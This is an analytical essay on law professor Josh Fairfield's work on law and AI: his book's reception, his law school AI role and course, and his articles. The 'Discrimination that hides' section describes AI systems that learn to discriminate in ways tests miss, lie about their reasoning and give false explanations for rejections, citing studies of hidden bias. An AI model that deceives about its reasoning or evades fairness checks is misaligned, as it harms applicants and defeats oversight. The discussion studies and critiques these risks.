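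In *Law and the Language of the Future*, an essay on his publisher's blog, Fairfield (2021) gives examples of law keeping up with technology. Australia and New Zealand acted promptly against violent material on social media. Australia's parliament passed a law less than three weeks after a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch in March 2019. Germany restricted Nazi propaganda on Facebook after the company claimed this was impossible. The European Union passed, tested and revised its data protection law, and American states began to copy it because they were tired of waiting for Congress.

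European data protection law is the best of these examples because it is broadly worded and regularly revised. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains that the law has no specific rules for security cameras or workplace monitoring, but applies to both whenever they involve personal data. Lawmakers have kept adapting it since the 1970s. Still, the same study finds weaknesses in how current law deals with discrimination by AI, and concludes that Europe probably needs more regulation.

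The foreign examples show that law doesn't inevitably lag behind technology, which defeats the strongest version of the companies' argument. They give less support to Fairfield's account of how law adapts, because they mainly involve legislatures passing statutes, while his case for American law rests largely on judges reasoning by analogy. American judges do plenty of that, but the United States has little federal privacy legislation. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) takes the more cautious view that law can change in response to new conditions but often reacts too late to be effective. That fits the American record better than the claim that law can't keep up or the claim that it can.

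### Reception

The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge held an event on the book in February 2021. Its announcement, *Can Democracy Keep Pace with Digital Technology?* (2021), called the book "striking" and repeated the propaganda argument without questioning it.

The publisher's page for *Runaway Technology* carries endorsements from three professors, Edward Castronova, Woodrow Hartzog and Aaron Perzanowski. Fairfield thanks all three for their ideas in the book's acknowledgements, so these are not independent reviews. The page also quotes three published reviews. Christina Spiesel, in the journal Metascience, found the book "stimulating, intelligent, challenging", and J. A. Stever, in Choice, highly recommended it. Sally Sax, in the Canadian Law Library Review, thought it would appeal to people interested in how legal language can bring about change. Publishers choose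 such extracts to sell books, so the extracts are a poor guide to what the reviewers disliked.

Readers on Goodreads were less enthusiastic, giving *Runaway Technology* an average of 3.4 stars out of 5, though from only 15 ratings. One of the three who wrote reviews said the book had persuaded him that law was up to the task. The other two complained that it wandered away from law and technology, and one of them also found its plans for the future too vague. Anonymous reviews deserve little weight, but the table of contents makes the first complaint understandable, since the middle of the book includes chapters on human language and on what went wrong with science. The complaint about vague plans is more serious because, if America's lag is a choice, as Fairfield argues, readers need to know what would make Congress choose differently.

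## Directing the law school's AI strategy and writing on generative AI

In October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, Washington and Lee's law school made Fairfield its first Director of Artificial Intelligence Legal Innovation Strategy. Generative AI, which is trained on large amounts of human work to produce new text, images or code, was becoming the hardest test yet of his claim that law can keep up with technology.

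### The post and its title

The director's job is to develop the school's AI policies and run programmes for students and staff, according to Washington and Lee University's *Josh Fairfield to Lead Law School Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. Fairfield also helps the university's teaching centre draw up principles for using AI across campus.

From the start, Fairfield opposed banning AI from coursework. He said nobody can reliably detect it in finished work, so the school had to teach students to use it well. Students first needed to learn that a legal database returns cases that exist, while a chatbot asked for a case with particular facts may invent one. A few months earlier, a federal judge in New York had fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited invented cases.

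Fairfield's basic rule for students is that AI may help with what they are doing but may not do it for them. He told Washington and Lee University that the rule is partly about honesty and partly about "producing law that is reflective of human concerns". He expects the university's Honor System to do more to uphold it than any technical fix.

His present title is slightly uncertain. Washington and Lee University's 2026 notice *Josh Fairfield Publishes Articles on AI’s Impact on the Law* calls him "AI Institute Director" but does not describe an institute. His faculty profile and the university's 2026 announcement of his new course use the original title. The newer title may reflect a recent change or just be loose wording, so the original is safer. The notice also says he frequently serves as an expert witness in litigation and arbitration, which his older biographies do not mention.

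### The first-year course

In 2026 the law school introduced AI for Legal Practice, a one-credit course that every new student must take before regular classes begin. Fairfield teaches it with Nate Reynolds, his co-author on *Give It Back*, who graduated from the school in 2022 and practises at the law firm Cleary Gottlieb.

Students watch two hours of recorded lessons before they arrive and spend six hours in class during orientation. According to Washington and Lee University's *Teaching Students to Think Like Lawyers in the Age of AI*, they learn how language models generate text and why the models sometimes make things up. "If AI hallucinates, it's our license on the line," Fairfield said. Students practise on Harvey, an AI platform built for lawyers. The course also compares general chatbots with research tools that retrieve real documents and write answers from them. Retrieval makes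 an invented case less likely, but a tool can still misdescribe a real one, so students learn to check the source.

Half of the recorded material is about cognitive security, Fairfield's term for protecting people's ability to think and work together from manipulation by AI and from overreliance on it. The two dangers call for different defences. Manipulation comes from a system that pursues a goal its user can't see, and *Is Your Brain Future-Proof?*, Washington and Lee University's announcement of a talk he gave in March 2026, concentrates on this danger. Overreliance doesn't require a hidden goal, since a student who lets an honest and accurate system summarise every case still won't learn to read cases.

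The course addresses overreliance by having students discuss when to work without AI. Eight hours is little time to form a habit, and the first students took the course only in 2026, so it is too early to know whether it changes how they work.

### The Last Human Question

Fairfield's broadest statement on AI risk is "The Last Human Question", a 2026 article in the West Virginia Law Review. He had used the same title for a September 2023 workshop, which Washington and Lee University advertised as a discussion of whether AI would help form legal principles or merely assist the people who do.

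In the article's abstract, Fairfield dismisses the fear that "the toasters will rise up". He expects AI to become competent at human tasks while remaining indifferent to human welfare. People who must charge enough to live on, such as translators, then have to compete with systems that produce similar work but don't need food or shelter.

The article focuses on how this competition affects law. Fairfield holds that law is a social technology that people make by talking to each other, and he calls the ability to agree on how to live together humanity's "evolutionary superpower". In his view, generative AI "spams the channel" by producing so much language that human voices and meanings get lost. AI could therefore damage law simply by doing what millions of users ask.

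When he took up the directorship, he described how this might happen in court. A lawyer uses AI to write a brief, the judge relies on the brief in writing an opinion, and the opinion becomes a precedent that later courts follow. As more lawyers do this, people write less and less of the law. Developers then train new systems on those opinions, so the next lawyer's AI learns from law that an earlier AI helped to write.

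Competition between lawyers could speed this up. In an interview with Justin Curl and Arvind Narayanan on the podcast of Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, one guest pointed out that clients care about winning or settling well, not the number of pages. If both sides produce a hundred times as much material, they do more work to reach the same result. A judge with far more to read would also have a stronger reason to let AI do the reading.

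Research by Fairfield's colleague Dan Johnson, a behavioural scientist, suggests another way AI could weaken the law's development. Johnson said in Washington and Lee University's *AI Conversations on Campus* that a chatbot sometimes makes one person's ideas a little more creative but narrows the range of ideas across a group, because everyone starts from the same suggestions. The common law depends on lawyers trying unusual analogies, most of which fail. If thousands of lawyers get the same analogy from the same few systems, each brief may improve while judges have fewer arguments to choose from.

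But AI can sometimes help people agree. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an experiment in which small groups in Britain discussed divisive political questions. An AI system read the members' opinions and drafted statements that the group might share. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided. The participants wrote the opinions themselves and criticised the drafts, so the system didn't replace their discussion. Fairfield's warning is more convincing when AI does replace discussion.

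In the abstract he promises "specific interventions" to keep the question of how to live together a human one, but does not name them. His public remarks give some idea of what he favours. He wants lawyers to supervise AI's use of precedents and make sure the law still reflects what people want. He has called for regulation so that a few corporations don't take the benefits of AI while everyone else bears the burdens. He also regards universities as a "safe harbor" for human thinking.

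None of this would stop a busy judge from copying a machine-written brief. Some American judges require lawyers to disclose their use of AI, which addresses the loop more directly. But if AI writing is as hard to detect as Fairfield believes, these rules depend on lawyers' honesty.

### Whether AI can develop the law

Fairfield has been optimistic about lawyers' jobs. In 2023 he said that finding the law had always been more than half of a lawyer's work, and that in future the job would be "only to evolve the law, which is one thing AI cannot do". He compared this to chess, where he said computers had overtaken human players but teams of people directing computers had since overtaken the computers.

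The chess claim was out of date. In 2005 two American amateurs with ordinary computers did win an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computer help. But chess programs have improved so much since then that a human partner adds very little. In correspondence chess, where players can consult programs for days before each move, almost every top-level game now ends in a draw.

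Chess also differs from law in a way that helps Fairfield's argument. He said the human teams won because people can change the rules of the system, but nobody can change the rules of chess during a game. The amateurs won by choosing well among their programs' suggestions. Legislators and judges can change the law, so their role in it rests on their authority and could survive even if AI became better than they are at legal reasoning.

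The claim that AI can't evolve the law is false if it refers to what AI can produce, because a court can change the law by adopting a new argument, whoever or whatever thought of it. The loop Fairfield himself describes depends on AI affecting the law's content, since otherwise machine-written briefs would be harmless. Avery (2026) reports in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* that judges and legislators already openly acknowledge using AI to draft opinions and shape statutes.

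His stronger point is that law has to express human agreement. AI can write a love letter, he says, but "can't mean it". Likewise, it can draft a rule against eviction in winter, but it can't commit a community to housing people through the cold. Avery similarly separates the "easy" problems of AI in law, such as accuracy and transparency, which have imaginable solutions, from the "hard" problem of whether the output would deserve to count as law even if AI copied human legal reasoning perfectly. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) objects on related grounds to using language models to interpret legal texts. It argues that a legitimate interpretation takes more than putting words on a page, and that supporters of the practice have no plausible account of what else is needed.

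Human authorship can't be the whole answer, because judges have long signed words they didn't write. Law clerks (Fairfield was one early in his career) draft opinions, and judges borrow passages from lawyers' briefs. An opinion becomes the judge's own when the judge has understood the reasoning, adopted it and will answer for it. Justice Jerod Tufte of the North Dakota Supreme Court takes this approach to AI. In the American Arbitration Association's *How Judges Can Use AI Without Losing Human Judgment*, he describes using AI tools to support his legal analysis while keeping the responsibility himself.

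By that standard, a judge who tests and rewrites a machine's draft is still making human law, unlike one who signs it unread. The two opinions could look identical, so the public could not tell how much of the law had received real human judgment, which is a good reason to take Fairfield's loop seriously.

In *Majoritarian Signals*, Hacohen and Elkin-Koren (2026) argue that courts could carefully use the output of language models as evidence of what people generally understand or expect. Many legal standards, such as reasonable behaviour, depend on these shared understandings, and the models could provide evidence of them because they learn common patterns from huge amounts of human writing. Using AI this way would give it a role in developing law without making it the source of the law's authority.

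Fairfield could reply that a model can reproduce an old consensus but not form a new one, since he has said that AI can only "recreate our normative legal universe". An American court using a model of majority opinion in 1950 might have found that racial segregation was reasonable. He could also argue that the evidence would get worse as people wrote more with AI, because the text used to train the models would increasingly reflect their own influence. Both are reasons to limit the method, but neither is enough reason for a judge to ignore such evidence altogether.

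Fairfield has also asked why "no one wants an AI to be their judge" when AI can write a judicial opinion. Some people seem willing to accept something close to an AI judge. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who now heads the American Arbitration Association, discussed its "AI Arbitrator" in The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges*. The association first offered it for construction disputes decided on documents alone, with a human arbitrator reviewing the decision.

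That is weak evidence about courts, because the parties choose the service, a person still makes the final decision, and the award binds only the parties. Two builders who want a quick answer about an unpaid invoice may be happy with a process they would reject in a criminal trial. An arbitration system can also decide thousands of cases without adding to the common law, so Fairfield could accept it and still object to AI judges.

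### Discrimination that hides

Fairfield used to describe AI's faults mainly as reflections of human ones. "Remember, it just learns from us," he told Washington and Lee University. "Generative Adversarial Discrimination", published in the Washington and Lee Journal of Civil Rights and Social Justice (2026), also blames how companies train and instruct AI. He argues that the "evolutionary logic" of training leads systems to target vulnerable groups, lie about their reasoning and resist detection.

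Training repeatedly adjusts a system in whatever direction raises its score. Suppose a company rewards a hiring system for choosing profitable employees and penalises it whenever a test finds discrimination. The system can avoid the penalty by treating applicants fairly or by discriminating in ways the test misses. If discrimination raises the profit score, the second method scores higher overall. The article's title appears to refer to generative adversarial networks, in which one AI system learns to make fakes that get past another system, which learns to spot them.

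Fairfield adds that "hidden core prompts" make the problem worse. These are instructions a company gives a system, and the people the system evaluates never see them. An employer might tell a system to prefer applicants who are likely to stay for years. The system could then mark down people with gaps in their careers, many of them mothers, and explain each rejection as a lack of experience.

Independent evidence supports part of this. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models matching texts in African American English and standard American English. The models produced positive descriptions of Black people when asked about them directly, but assigned speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs and were more likely to sentence them to death in hypothetical murder trials. Training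 on human feedback, which rewards answers that people approve of, made open prejudice less visible but did not remove hidden prejudice.

The same experiment counts against Fairfield's claim that at present "neither humans or AI" can detect such behaviour. The researchers found the bias by changing the dialect but not the meaning and comparing the answers. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) used a similar method to test hiring decisions, changing names that suggested an applicant's race or sex. In realistic settings the models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, and their written reasoning gave no sign of it. The finding supports Fairfield's warning about trusting a system's explanations, but is evidence against the idea that training always turns AI against vulnerable groups.

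A more defensible claim is that routine tests miss a lot. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* finds a large gap between how researchers measure bias and what regulators are trying to prevent. As a result, a system can pass as fair and still discriminate once it is in use, especially in complex or changing settings. The paper's four case studies show how this can happen and that better tests can reveal it.

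Discrimination against people who belong to two disadvantaged groups is particularly easy to miss. Suppose equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men apply for a job, and a system interviews 35% of the Black women and 50% of everyone else. American regulators commonly treat a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as a warning sign. The overall rate is 42.5% for women and for Black applicants, which is 85% of the rate for men and for white applicants, so the system passes on both sex and race. Only a comparison of all four groups shows that Black women's rate is 70% of the others'.

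Fairfield's abstract calls for new legal tools to detect and prevent discrimination and to penalise organisations that deploy discriminatory AI, but does not specify them. American law already has one suitable tool in the doctrine of disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a practice can be illegal because of its unequal results, even if nobody intended them, unless the employer can justify the practice. The plaintiff therefore doesn't have to find out how the system reached its decisions. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* argues that the doctrine is essential for this reason, while accepting that a well-designed tool could be fairer than a prejudiced manager.

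The doctrine has two weaknesses here. A rejected applicant rarely has the figures for everyone else who applied, so the law would need to make companies keep and disclose these records. In April 2025, President Donald Trump also ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, which leaves more enforcement to private lawsuits.

### Polluted data and an unfinished book

*Clean Data* (2025) applies the idea of a loop to the environment. Fairfield argues that if data is "the new oil", corrupted training data is a new form of pollution. Suppose a government follows an AI system's recommendation to plant one kind of tree across a region. Satellites later photograph the trees, and developers train the next system on the pictures. That system may then treat a landscape the first one helped create as the region's natural state.

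Repeating this many times can cause model collapse, in which AI trained on the output of earlier AI gradually loses the rarer features of the original data. Developers can reduce the risk by adding to the original data instead of replacing it. This works less well for a landscape, because old photographs of a forest don't show how the forest would have responded to today's climate. Fairfield also argues that current laws on AI fit environmental uses poorly.

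Before a sabbatical, he told Washington and Lee University that he would use it to finish a third book, on how social media failed to bring people closer together and what will happen as AI takes over those spaces. He has since spent a research sabbatical in New Zealand, but the book does not seem to have appeared. Washington and Lee School of Law's *Law Library Fall Scholarship 2025*, which lists the faculty's publications since 2022, includes several of his articles but no book. His profile on the law school's website still lists only *Owned* and *Runaway Technology*.
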